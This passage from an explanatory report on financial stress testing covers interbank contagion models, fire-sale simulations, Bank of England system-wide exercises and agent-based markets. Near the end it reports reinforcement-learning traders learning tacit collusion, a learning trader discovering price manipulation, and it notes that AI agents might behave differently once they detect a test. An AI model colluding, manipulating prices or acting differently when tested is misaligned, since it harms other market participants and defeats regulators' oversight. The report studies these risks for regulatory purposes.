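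Researchers can also simulate a known type of failure with participants that have not yet caused one. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, added 400 AI trading agents to a simulated crash like the one in 2010. The agents' decisions followed those of a large language model that sells when prices fall, and the crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard limits on losses, enforced outside the model, removed the extra fall. Whether the result applies to real markets depends on how closely the simulation resembles them, but a firm can add such limits without knowing what would set off the next crash.

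The Bank of England's remark in November 2026 about "multi-agent dynamics" does not show that AI agents have already caused a failure in a market by reacting to one another. The summary of its report refers to recent incidents without naming any, then discusses cyber and operational risks, not trading.

### Hindsight and missing records

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. In an experiment in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Readers of a post-mortem are in the same position. On the morning of the 2010 sell program, a fund manager could have pointed to two earlier sales of similar size that had not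 caused a crash, though the program looks reckless now.

The written warnings from Jacobs and Grossman are better evidence of foresight than any later claim that the 1987 crash was obvious, because nobody could revise them after the crash. But anyone who starts from a disaster and looks back for warnings will find the ones that came true and overlook the rest. Suppose experts warn of 100 failures, and five failures occur in the next ten years, four of which were on the list. Someone reviewing the five would conclude that experts foresaw 80% of them. Yet only 4% of the warnings would have come true, and a firm reading the list at the start would have had to decide which of the 100 to spend money on.

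Some of the other 96 may have been false alarms, and others may have come to nothing because somebody acted on them. The two look the same to outsiders. If Waddell & Reed had chosen a program with a price limit on 6 May, the day would probably have been remembered only as a bad one for Greek debt, and no agency would have written a report on it. Most companies have little reason to publish the failures they prevent, so the public record probably makes testing look less effective than it is. Amazon's engineers were a rare exception when they published the fault that took 35 steps to appear, which they had found in a model.

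## Network models of contagion and the behaviour they leave out

Amazon's engineers could model part of DynamoDB because they had designed it. Nobody designed the banking system as a whole, but regulators can often find out what banks own and what they owe one another. Network models use this information to calculate how one bank's losses would spread to others. They estimate the second-round losses that a conventional stress test leaves out, usually on the assumption that banks do nothing while the losses spread.

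### Who gets paid when a bank falls short

Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 but has only 4, while B owes bank C 8 and has 1 of its own. A pays B 4, so B has 5 and pays it all to C, which is left 3 short. C's loss is only half of A's shortfall of 6 because B expected to have 3 left over after paying its debts, and that surplus absorbed the other half.

The calculation is harder when banks lend in circles, since what A can pay may depend on what C pays A. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published the standard solution in 2001. It rests on two rules, which *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024) calls limited liability and absolute priority: a bank never pays more than it has, and its shareholders get nothing until it has paid its creditors in full. Creditors of a failed bank share what is left in proportion to what it owes them. In symbols,

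pᵢ = min(p̄ᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ),

where p̄ᵢ is what bank i owes, pᵢ is what it actually pays, cᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. A set of payments that satisfies this equation for every bank at once is a clearing vector.

To find one, a computer first assumes that every bank receives everything it is owed, and checks which banks still could not pay. In the example, only A could not. The computer then cuts A's payment to 4, which makes B fail too, so it cuts B's payment to 5. It stops when no further bank fails.

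### Why the cascades are usually small

By late 2009, researchers had published more than 15 simulations of this kind for real banking systems, most using a simpler method that fixes in advance how much creditors lose. Upper (2011) reviewed them in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could do great damage. In the worst cases, the failure of one bank brought down others with 20% of the system's assets in Belgium and 16% in Italy and the UK. A German simulation reached 76%, but only 15% once it included guarantees from the state and other banks. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. Upper knew of no real bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although government rescues may have prevented such failures.

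In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) give an example that helps to explain these results. A hub bank has 150 of outside assets. It owes 100 to creditors outside the network and 10 to each of four smaller banks, so its net worth is 10. Each smaller bank has a net worth of 5. If the hub loses 80, it has 70 left to cover debts of 140, so it pays half of each. Its shareholders lose 10, the outside creditors lose 50 and the four banks lose 5 each. The hub has lost more than half of its assets, but only a quarter of the loss has reached other banks, and none of them has defaulted.

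Glasserman and Young prove that the extra losses from lending links between financial firms are usually modest for a wide range of shocks. This holds even if the tester knows little about who has lent to whom. The danger is greatest when the failing bank is large, has borrowed heavily and owes much of its debt to other financial firms. But the result covers only losses that pass from debtor to creditor, and Glasserman and Young conclude that large-scale contagion needs another channel, such as fire sales or a loss of confidence.

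Most of the simulations in Upper's survey also started with the failure of a single bank in an otherwise healthy system, whereas most real crises hit several banks at once. In Austrian simulations that applied common shocks, contagion was much more likely when banks were already weak.

### Passing on distress before default

A loan can lose value long before the borrower defaults. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by banking regulators that about two-thirds of the losses banks attributed to counterparties' credit risk in 2007–2009 came from falls in market value rather than defaults.

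DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, includes such losses. *Leveraging the network* (2015) gives the reasoning behind it: a bank that has lost some of its equity is closer to default, so its debts are already worth less to whoever holds them. The measure of a bank's distress, h, is the share of its original equity that it has lost. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) gives the rule for updating it as

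hᵢ(t+1) = min{1, hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ / Eᵢ) hⱼ(t)},

where Wᵢⱼ is what bank i has lent to bank j and Eᵢ is bank i's original equity. The sum includes only banks that are in distress and have not yet passed it on. Each bank does so once, which stops the same loss from going round a circle of lenders for ever but leaves out any later rounds.

Suppose banks X, Y and Z each have equity of 10. Y has lent X 15, and Z has lent Y 10. If X loses 2, its distress under DebtRank is 0.2, so Y marks down its loan by 20% and loses 3. Y's distress is then 0.3, so Z marks down its loan by 30% and also loses 3. The total loss is 8. Under the clearing method it would be 2, because X and Y can still pay everything they owe. DebtRank also gives larger losses after a default, because it writes off the whole loan, while the clearing method deducts only what the borrower fails to pay.

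The larger figure may be too high, because few lenders would mark down a loan by a fifth when the borrower had lost a fifth of its equity. *Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015) argues that in DebtRank even tiny changes in equity from daily market movements have a sizeable effect on other banks, and proposes a non-linear version that reduces the effect of small losses. DebtRank may be more useful for comparing banks than for estimating losses. It showed that some relatively small banks could be among the most dangerous because of their position in the network, which led to talk of banks being "too central to fail".

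### Banks that sit tight

In all these calculations, losses move through the network but the banks never make a decision. Upper writes that they "sit tight" while their counterparties get into trouble. Real banks hoard cash, refuse to renew loans, sell assets early and look for safer partners. Each action protects the bank that takes it but may hurt others.

A change to the first example shows how much this can matter. Suppose A still owes B 10 and has 4 in cash, but also owns a loan that will pay 8 next year. A is solvent, and the clearing method takes assets at their book value, so it has A pay B in full. But then B hears a rumour and demands its money today, when A's loan would fetch only 2. A can pay only 6, which leaves B with 7 and C 1 short. Nobody had lost anything before B acted, and nobody could have predicted from a record of debts whether B would believe the rumour.

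One Swiss study in Upper's survey simulated such a withdrawal on a national scale by supposing that all banks, each solvent at the start, called in their loans to one another at once. Banks holding almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, but those that became insolvent held under 5%. The researcher had to impose the withdrawal, so the simulation shows what a general run would do but not what might start one.

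The collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 fits this pattern better than the domino pattern. The cost of insuring its debt had been rising for months, and lenders had become less willing to fund it. After it collapsed, no major institution failed because of direct losses on Lehman's debts, but lending stopped because of uncertainty about who might fail next. Upper thinks the best simulations of the time would probably have missed this, even though economists already knew that fear could have such an effect.

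The links between banks also change. Glasserman and Young note that the Eisenberg-Noe model does not explain why banks lend to one another. A bank that stops lending to a weak partner removes a link through which losses could have spread, but doing so may cause the partner to fail.

### Adding forced sales

Fire sales are the behaviour modellers have added most often. They can spread losses between banks that have never lent to one another but hold the same assets.

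In *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2014), every bank that makes a loss sells assets until its ratio of debt to equity is back where it was. It sells the same proportion of everything it owns, and every €10 billion of sales lowers the price of the asset by 0.1%. The paper applies these rules to 90 European banks, using data from the 2011 EU stress test, and simulates a halving in the value of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt. The direct loss was 40.1% of the banks' combined equity, and a single round of fire sales added a loss equal to 245% of that equity.

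That result depends heavily on what banks sell. When the economists restricted sales to government bonds, the fire-sale loss fell to 23% of equity. Bond prices dropped further, but the loans that made up most of the banks' assets kept their value.

The assumed price impact matters just as much. In an example from the slides for an early version of the model, also called *Vulnerable Banks*, the Belgian-French bank Dexia loses €2 billion on Greek bonds. To restore its leverage, it sells €62 billion of assets, including about €2 billion of Italian bonds. This lowers the price of Italian bonds by 2% and costs the German bank Commerzbank €220 million. With the price impact in the 2014 version, which is a hundred times smaller, Commerzbank would lose €2.2 million.

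Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, doubt that banks would sell at a loss just to keep their leverage constant. In their model, a bank sells only when its assets exceed 33 times its equity, the limit they take from international rules, and then sells enough to bring the ratio down to about 31. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and €4 billion of equity. If it lost €0.5 billion, it would sell €12 billion of assets under the constant-leverage rule of Greenwood and colleagues and nothing under Cont and Schaanning's rule. If it lost €1.1 billion, it would sell about €26 billion under the constant-leverage rule and about €8 billion under Cont and Schaanning's.

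Cont and Schaanning also used trading volumes and volatility to estimate a separate price impact for each type of asset, and let banks sell securities but not loans. They drew on the same 2011 data, but their shocks were falls in the value of property loans in different parts of Europe.

| Model | When banks sell | What they sell | Price fall from €10 billion of sales | Fire-sale loss, as a share of equity |
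|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | After any loss | A slice of everything | 0.1% for every asset | 245% |
| The same, with a different selling rule | After any loss | Government bonds only | 0.1% for every asset | 23% |
| Cont and Schaanning | After breaching a limit | A slice of their securities | 0.002% for US government bonds, 0.58% for Portuguese ones | 20–40% |

The shocks differ, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. But Cont and Schaanning also ran both selling rules on their own shocks. If banks sold after any loss, fire sales cost more than 30% of equity, however small the shock. If they sold only after breaching the limit, small shocks caused no fire sales, and losses jumped once the shock passed a tipping point, as they do in the toy market of ten programs. For individual banks, losses under the two rules could differ by several orders of magnitude.

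The tipping point depended on the assumed price impact. Cont and Schaanning varied how long banks had to sell assets, from one day to 100, which changes the price impact tenfold. Their results ranged from no fire sales to the failure of every bank.

Some of their findings matter for stress tests even if the exact numbers are wrong. With moderate shocks to Spanish property loans, up to ten of the 90 banks had enough capital to survive the initial loss but not the fire sale that followed. The British bank HSBC held less than €0.5 billion of these loans, so a 5.5% fall in their value would cost it about €25 million directly. Fire sales by other banks would cost it another €2.7 billion. A regulator could reproduce the total loss across all banks by assuming a larger initial shock, but the loss would fall on the wrong banks, and HSBC would look safe under any plausible fall in Spanish property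 values. This weakens the argument that a harsh enough scenario can replace modelling feedback, at least when the regulator uses the results to set each bank's capital requirement.

Pekárek (2022), in *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, combined elements of Cont and Schaanning's model with another fire-sale model and also estimated a large effect, with fire sales adding 69% to the losses in the 2018 EU stress test.

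There is less evidence from real markets. Greenwood and colleagues checked their estimates against the share prices of 49 listed banks between the end of 2009 and July 2011. Banks that were more exposed to others' sales in the model had lower returns, but this exposure explained only 9% of the differences. The fire sale in the model also did not take place, so the share prices can reflect only what investors feared.

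### Measured exposures and assumed behaviour

Modellers can reasonably defend leaving behaviour out because they would have to assume a selling rule, whereas regulators can collect data on exposures. The gap between 245% and 23% shows how much the result depends on that assumption. With a passive model, two people who have the same data can at least agree on the answer.

Such models can also guide supervisors even when they do not forecast losses accurately. In Upper's own work on German data, some of the same banks appeared as possible sources of contagion however he specified the model. A Mexican study found that the failure of certain small banks could bring down others, a danger that had probably gone unnoticed. Data on banks' holdings can also improve the choice of scenarios. In *Measuring systemic risk*, Schaanning and Cont compared the 2016 EU stress scenario with the scenario that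 would have spread most widely through banks' shared holdings, and found that the official scenario did not precisely target the weak points.

But exposures are often measured less well than this defence implies. Usually only the two parties to an interbank loan can see it, and *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) describes knowledge of the complete network as a strong assumption. Where regulators have only each bank's total lending, researchers typically assume that the bank spreads it as evenly as possible across all the others. Real banks deal with a few partners, so this assumption tends to make contagion look less likely than it is, but more severe when it happens.

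A model that leaves out behaviour still assumes a rule, which is that banks do nothing. Upper thought this assumption suited only events that nobody foresees and that end before banks can react, which is partly why he judged the models unready for stress tests. Few events end before automated traders can react, because they react in milliseconds. It is better to run the models on the measured data under several selling rules. A bank that fails under every rule needs attention whichever one is right. If it fails under only one, the regulator has a specific question to ask it.

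### What a map of AI systems would record

A comparable map of AI systems would have agents in place of banks. For each agent, it would record the model and version it runs on, the data it reads, the tools it can use, and the other agents it can ask for information or work. Shared models and data would point to possible common-cause failures and herding, while calls between agents would show where one agent's error could become another's input. Darius and colleagues have devised Agentology, a diagram language for drawing such systems.

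The bank models can calculate contagion because every link has a sum of money attached. Links between agents would need similar quantities, such as how much an agent may spend based on another's answer, or how many requests a shared service can handle per minute. A map of these links would also have to extend well beyond one firm's suppliers. Cont and Schaanning found that many pairs of European banks had no securities in common, but in every such case a third bank's holdings overlapped with those of both.

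Links that agents form while running are the hardest to record. An interbank loan lasts at least overnight, but an agent may find another agent, use it and disconnect within seconds. Logs would capture the link only afterwards. Researchers who reconstruct overnight loans from payment records have the same problem, since they can identify a loan only once the borrower has repaid it.

New links may also be most common under stress. Suppose 300 purchasing agents normally get prices from 300 different suppliers' agents. A network fault cuts off those suppliers, and each purchasing agent searches for a substitute. They all choose the same one, which can answer 50 requests a minute, so the last agent in the queue waits six minutes for a price. A map of the network from the day before would show 300 separate links and no bottleneck.

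A company can prevent some of this by giving its agents a fixed list of other agents they may contact. The map would then contain every possible link, but it still would not show which links the agents would use when their usual contacts stopped responding.

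## Exercises in which firms play their own responses

A regulator that does not know how a firm would react to a shock can ask the firm. In these exercises, the organiser writes a scenario with an initial shock, sends it to many firms and asks each what it would do. The organiser then works out how their combined actions would affect markets and sends the result back so that the firms can answer again. Most of these exercises are exploratory, meaning that firms do not pass or fail.

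### Fifty firms and a two-week shock

The Bank of England launched the first such exercise to cover a whole financial system, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in June 2023. About 50 firms took part, including large banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. According to the Bank of England's final report (2024), these firms accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts and managed over 90% of the money in the liability-driven investment funds at the centre of the 2022 gilt crisis.

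In the scenario, a sudden rise in geopolitical tension hit markets for ten trading days. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as in March 2020. A hedge fund outside the exercise also defaulted. The Bank gave firms a day-by-day account of events and the paths of about 40 market variables.

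In the first round, each firm estimated its losses and reported what it would do and why. Banks also said which other participants they would lend to. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to include firms outside the sample, and compared what firms expected of one another with what those firms had said they would do. It then told participants about the mismatches and gave them a harsher scenario, in which corporate bonds fell further and borrowing and hedging became harder. In the second round, firms said whether they would change their plans.

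### Where firms' expectations clashed

The most serious mismatch concerned repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo to meet at least some urgent cash needs. But over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Banks would have renewed existing repo for almost all the participating clients but increased it for fewer than 20% of them. The banks had the money to lend more but were worried about which client might default next.

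Each side's plan was reasonable by itself. A test of one fund could easily have missed the problem, because the tester would have had to guess what the banks would do. The mismatch did little damage in this scenario, since the funds needed little extra repo and could use other sources of cash. In a more severe scenario, funds refused repo might have had to sell assets.

Predictions also differed on initial margin, the deposit a clearing house requires in case a trader defaults. The median bank that dealt with clearing houses predicted an increase nine times as large as the clearing house did. Many firms had extrapolated from earlier crises, such as early 2020, when these deposits rose by 40% worldwide. But the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so the new shock raised the deposits they required by less than 5%.

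This mistake was on the safe side, but after a long calm period the same method could lead firms to expect too little. The Bank of England also found that many firms set their risk limits using recent data. As the last crisis drops out of that data, the limits may loosen together across the system and then tighten together in the next crisis, which would be herding caused by a common input.

### How a repair moved the pressure

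The gilt market held up. Funds and pension schemes sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, and banks and hedge funds bought them. But just £0.5 billion more in sales of long-dated gilts would have used up the amount banks were willing to hold without charging more.

Liability-driven funds had larger buffers than in 2022 and did not need to sell gilts, but they wanted to refill those buffers quickly. Most managers said they would act once a fund could no longer withstand a further 3-percentage-point rise in yields. They would ask the fund's pension schemes for enough money to withstand a rise of 3.5 to 3.7 points, and would expect the money within a week or two. These requests totalled £16.5 billion.

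Many schemes planned to raise the money by selling corporate bonds, often from a pre-agreed list and regardless of price. Insurers and banks were selling too. Banks were willing to hold about £4 billion of these bonds temporarily, which left about £3 billion of sell orders without a buyer. Other investors said they might buy eventually, but they needed weeks or months to study the bonds or find money, and some would have needed the repo that banks were refusing to provide. The Bank called the result a "jump to illiquidity".

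Regulators had made the gilt market safer after 2022, and the exercise showed that part of the pressure would now fall on corporate bonds. This is good evidence for the method, because the result depended on funds, pension schemes, insurers and banks all acting at once. Someone who had studied only the 2022 crisis would probably have written a scenario that looked for problems in gilts again.

In the second round, the Bank lowered corporate bond prices further and firms chose their responses again, which a fixed scenario does not allow. Most sellers still wanted to sell, but some insurers and pension schemes began to buy, and the unfilled orders fell to about £2 billion. The lower prices caused little new selling, so the Bank found no sign of a spiral like the one in 2022.

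### How much two rounds can find

Two rounds are enough when k, the strength of feedback in the earlier formula, is small. The first set of answers lets the organiser calculate the first wave of selling, and each later set adds one more wave. After n rounds, the organiser has found a fraction 1 − kⁿ⁺¹ of the total fall.

| k | Total fall, as a multiple of the shock | Share found after two rounds | Share found after ten rounds |
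|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 49% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27% | 69% |

An organiser can do better by comparing the rounds. In the toy market of ten programs, a shock of 2 lowers the price to 98, and one firm reports a sale. The organiser lowers the price to 97 for the second round, and a second firm reports a sale. The exercise has found only two of the ten sales, but the second round produced as many sales as the first, a warning that the selling may not fade.

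Asking each firm for its rule is better still. If the organiser asks the ten firms at what price they would sell, their answers run from 98 down to 89, and the organiser can work out the whole cascade from one round. The fund managers who named a threshold of 3 percentage points gave the Bank this kind of answer. But the organiser still has to estimate how far each sale moves the price. In the Bank's exercise, staff used the first set of answers to decide how much harsher to make the second scenario.

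### Whether firms would do what they say

A firm's answers are most credible when it has already committed to a course of action. A pension scheme that has signed a list of assets to sell will probably sell them. Banks' willingness to buy is less certain, and the Bank of England acknowledged that decision-makers at banks might be more cautious in a real crisis. Most hedge funds did not model their own actions in detail. Firms also had far longer to think than they would in a crisis. Answering to their regulators may have encouraged them to sound prudent, though the lack of a pass mark should have reduced that temptation.

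Later events provide a partial check on the exercise, which used firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, but by late 2024 they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if a similar shock came with a 10% cut in repo lending to them, they might sell up to £5 billion of gilts, more than banks had room to absorb. In March 2026 hedge funds cut this borrowing by £19 billion, and the market coped. The Bank had identified the right sellers. Its estimate of what the market could absorb looks too low for a sale that took a month, but might still be right for one that took two weeks.

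The starting date therefore mattered as much as the shock. When an exercise takes more than a year, the system it describes has already changed by the time the results come out. This is partly why the Bank now wants to run its own simulations between exercises.

Some important participants were also missing. The sample leaned towards large, established firms, and some hedge funds said that others outside it might be more vulnerable. The Bank interviewed non-bank trading firms but did not include them as participants. Such firms do much of the fastest electronic trading, so the exercise had little chance of finding a failure like the 2010 flash crash. Even if they had taken part, the exercise ran in daily steps, which would have hidden a failure of that kind.

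### The private-markets exercise

The Bank of England's second system-wide exercise, launched in December 2025, covers private equity funds, which buy whole companies, often with borrowed money, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. The Bank does not regulate these funds and cannot make them take part, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*, but 46 firms agreed to join, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). The Bank says that the private-market managers among them account for about a third of UK buyouts and half of private lending to UK companies. Firms that expect to look bad have the most reason to stay out, so those that did not join may be weaker than those that did.

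Participants may use outside advisers, as Lyon (2026) reports in *Private credit firms draft in City advisers to help with 'meltdown' stress test*. Advisers may improve the calculations, but they also make the answers less like the decisions a firm would make under pressure.

The scenario lasts five years instead of two weeks. UK output falls by 4%, the Bank's interest rate reaches 7% and technology shares lose half their value. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) also specifies a good deal of behaviour. Some investors try to withdraw more than funds allow, banks suspend dividends, and many institutions look for ways to provide new capital, which dampens the stress. These details give participants something concrete to respond to, but they also fix in advance some of what the exercise could have revealed. If participants' answers imply less new capital than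 the scenario includes, the Bank can correct the scenario in the second round.

The first round was in its final stages in October 2026, according to Claims Journal, and the Bank expects to publish its final report in early 2027.

### Rehearsing cyberattacks and outages

The Bank of England also asks firms to play through cyberattacks and outages, and its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* summarises what they learned. In the 2022 test, firms responded to a hypothetical incident that corrupted data in a retail payment system. They learned that, besides planning another way to send payments, they needed to limit the harm from payments that did not arrive, for example by giving customers credit. The Financial Policy Committee used the results to revise how much disruption to payments it would tolerate.

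The 2024 test covered services that financial firms provide to one another, and its findings are closer to those of the market exercise. When a cyberattack hits one organisation, others may disconnect from it to protect themselves. If every bank disconnects from a clearing house because of a minor infection, the disconnections could do more harm than the attack. The test found that firms needed to understand disconnection better, so that they could keep some connections open, depending on the risk, and services could continue.

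Neither the market exercise nor the cyber tests combined a falling market with an overloaded supplier. The market exercise included no outages, and most participants expected operational problems to have little financial effect. But several pointed out that many asset managers now pay outside companies to run their trading or back offices, and that these companies could become bottlenecks when everyone trades at once.

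The 2026 operational test uses a scenario of a failure at a cloud provider, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. The 2027 test will add threats from the most advanced AI models. The Bank is preparing a separate exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, explained this emphasis in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026). He wrote that future tests would probably need to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at the same time, because AI could leave less time to contain them. He added that errors and outages could occur across connected systems even without an attack, because firms and suppliers will have to install fixes faster and more often if AI finds many more software flaws. In all these plans, people still decide how to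 respond to a shock that AI has changed.

### When AI agents make the decisions

That would no longer be enough if the Bank chose AI turmoil for its next system-wide exercise. According to Claims Journal, it had not yet made that choice in October 2026. To study herding among trading agents with a questionnaire, the Bank would have to ask managers what their agents would do.

A manager in the toy market could look in the program's code to find the price at which it would sell. A language-model agent with a general instruction, such as "protect the fund's capital", has no such price written down. Its manager can report the agent's hard limits, such as the largest position it may hold, but may have to run the agent to learn what it does within them.

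Suppose ten managers each run their agent 100 times at a price of 95, and each agent sells in 60 of the runs. All ten truthfully report a 60% chance of a sale, and the organiser expects six sales. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all ten sell together is 0.6%. If they run on the same model and react to the same detail in the news, that chance could be as high as 60%. The managers' reports are identical in both cases, so the organiser cannot use them to tell a fairly safe market from a dangerous one.

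Connecting the agents to a shared simulated exchange would show the difference. Each firm could keep its agent on its own computers, receive prices and news from the organiser, and send back orders. Those orders would set the price, so staff would not have to decide how much harsher to make the next round. At 30 seconds a round, the organiser could run 50 rounds in 25 minutes, enough to find over 99% of the fall even with k at 0.9. The organiser could also repeat the exercise many times with different news, or replace one firm's agent to see whether a cascade depended on it.

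The Bank's published plans do not include connecting firms' agents in this way. Researchers have built artificial markets in which language models act as portfolio managers, but a regulator would need to test the agents that firms use, with the same instructions, data and limits. Those agents might also behave differently if they detected signs of a test.

The organiser would still have to write the news and simulate everyone who was absent, including buyers who might stop a fall in prices. Firms' staff would also need to take part, because they can switch an agent off or, as in 2010, keep it out of the market after an automatic stop. The exercise would therefore have to run partly at human speed, with staff watching the same screens as in a real crisis and having no time to consult an adviser.

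## Simulated markets with rule-following and learning agents

The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise took more than a year and gave firms two chances to respond. An agent-based model, like the one researchers built of the 2010 crash, replaces each firm with a rule for how it would behave, so a computer can run hundreds of rounds in seconds and start again with different conditions. The rules may be wrong, but the agents' reactions set the price. In some newer models, the agents also learn their own rules and have developed behavior that nobody programmed.

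### One step at a time

In each step of such a model, every agent follows its rule to decide what to buy or sell, based on the price and its own finances. The agents' combined orders move the price, and the computer revalues what each agent owns before the next step.

Suppose two funds each own £100 million of the same bond and have each borrowed £80 million, so 20% of their assets are their own money. Fund A sells bonds if this ratio drops below 18%, and fund B sells if it drops below 17%. When either fund sells, it sells enough to get back to 20% and uses the money to repay debt. Every £10 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Bad news takes the price from 100 to 97.

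| Step | Price | Fund A's ratio | Fund B's ratio | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | A sells £12.0 million |
| 2 | 95.8 | 19.0% | 16.5% | B sells £16.7 million |
| 3 | 94.2 | 17.7% | 18.6% | A sells £9.7 million |
| 4 | 93.3 | 19.2% | 17.9% | Nobody sells |

If a tester fixed the price at 97, fund A would sell £12 million, fund B would do nothing, and each fund would lose £3 million. When the funds react to each other, each loses just over £6 million, and fund B makes the largest single sale.

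If sales move the price only half as much, fund A's first sale lowers it to 96.4, which leaves fund B just above its limit, and the selling stops. The test with a fixed price gives the same result for both markets.

### A stress test with banks and funds

Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions*, found the same ambiguity in a model of the European financial system. They started from the 2018 EU-wide bank stress test and added investment funds and hedge funds. The simulation applies the official shock once. At each later step, it revalues every institution's contracts, calculates the payments due, checks each institution's position against its limits and lets the institutions act. It ends when the system settles or after a maximum number of steps.

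In the model, trouble can spread through defaults, fire sales, withdrawn funding and margin calls (demands for more collateral when an institution's existing collateral loses value).

The rules are more detailed than in most of the network models. Each institution keeps a safety margin above its limits, and its response depends on which limit it is close to. For example, a bank that sells government bonds to repay debt improves its ratio of capital to total assets. The sale does not change its risk-weighted ratio if regulators give those bonds a risk weight of zero, so a bank close to its limit on that ratio has to do something else.

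In the most extreme result Farmer and colleagues report, five times as many banks failed with all the channels active as when each channel was run separately and the failures were added up. Suppose a bank can absorb a loss of 10, and loses 6 if only defaults spread and 6 if only prices fall. It survives each test but fails when both happen together, so adding the separate results would miss its failure. Losses on defaults did the most damage in liquid markets, where institutions could easily sell their assets. In less liquid markets, forced sales did the most damage and also made the other channels worse.

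The results also suggest that large capital buffers may not protect against every shock. A bank that refuses to let its buffer shrink has to sell assets after a loss, as banks do in Greenwood and colleagues' model. Banks' willingness to use their buffers therefore made a large difference to how far the shock spread. The economists also concluded that regulators who set buffers using tests that leave out feedback could severely underestimate the buffers the system needs.

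Limits set by lenders can start a fire sale, as can limits set by regulators. Bookstaber, Paddrik and Tivnan's 2014 model of fire sales and funding includes a minimum that lenders impose, as Farmer and colleagues explain. Suppose regulators require capital of 3% of assets, but short-term lenders stop renewing loans to any bank below 4%. A bank at 3.8% meets the legal requirement but must find cash to repay its lenders, and may have to sell assets to get it. Those sales could then push other banks below 4%. A conventional test that compared each bank with the legal minimum would pass them all.

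### Traders that learn to collude

The agents in these models keep the same rules. If a regulator changes a requirement, the modeller has to guess how the agents' rules would change, which is Lucas's objection again. Agents that learn can adapt by themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward such as a trading profit, and gradually favours the actions that have brought the highest rewards.

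Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used a simple version called Q-learning. Each trader keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every action in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α, the weight on new experience, is 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profit, is 0.95. Traders choose mostly at random at first and later pick the action with the highest estimate.

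The simulated market has two such traders, who know what an asset is worth before anyone else does. Some of the other participants trade at random, others respond to the price but not to news, and a market maker sets the price. In each round, the two traders choose one of 15 order sizes. They can see the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but cannot send messages.

The two traders would both earn more by buying less, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each unit the traders buy raises the price by 1. If both buy 4 units, the price rises by 8 and each earns (12 − 8) × 4 = 16. If both buy 3, each earns 18. But if one buys 3, the other can earn 20.25 by buying 4.5, which leaves the first with 13.5. Two traders who care only about the current round will therefore buy 4 each.

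Across 1,000 simulated markets with little random trading, the learning traders closed about 75% of the gap between the competitive profit and what a perfect cartel would earn. Their profit was about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, each would earn 17.5 instead of 16.

The two traders sustained their collusion by reacting to the last price. After an unusually large price move, both traded aggressively in the next round, which cut their profits. When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order for a single round, it gained at the other's expense, but then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual before returning to restraint. When the researchers hid the last price, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the collusion depended on reacting to that price, at least in this market.

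When there was a lot of random trading, the traders reached a similar result in a cruder way. Large orders sometimes made big losses through bad luck. The trader then lowered its estimate of how profitable large orders were and stopped placing them, so the estimate was never corrected. After a lucky gain, it kept repeating the action and the estimate came back down. Both traders ended up too cautious, which happened to be profitable for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

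Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative and the market less liquid, though neither is a crash. A tester could not have found either by running one trader alone. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) therefore argues that regulators need to study how such algorithms interact.

The traders in the collusion study needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round a second, that would take between eight months and about 1,600 years, though firms could do most of the training in a simulator. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) found that a single learning trader could discover profitable ways to manipulate a price from a fairly small set of data, as long as the market was not too volatile. This is a reason not to rely on slow learning as a safeguard. The two traders in the collusion study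 used the same algorithm and settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but is not necessary for it. They describe their study as a proof of concept.

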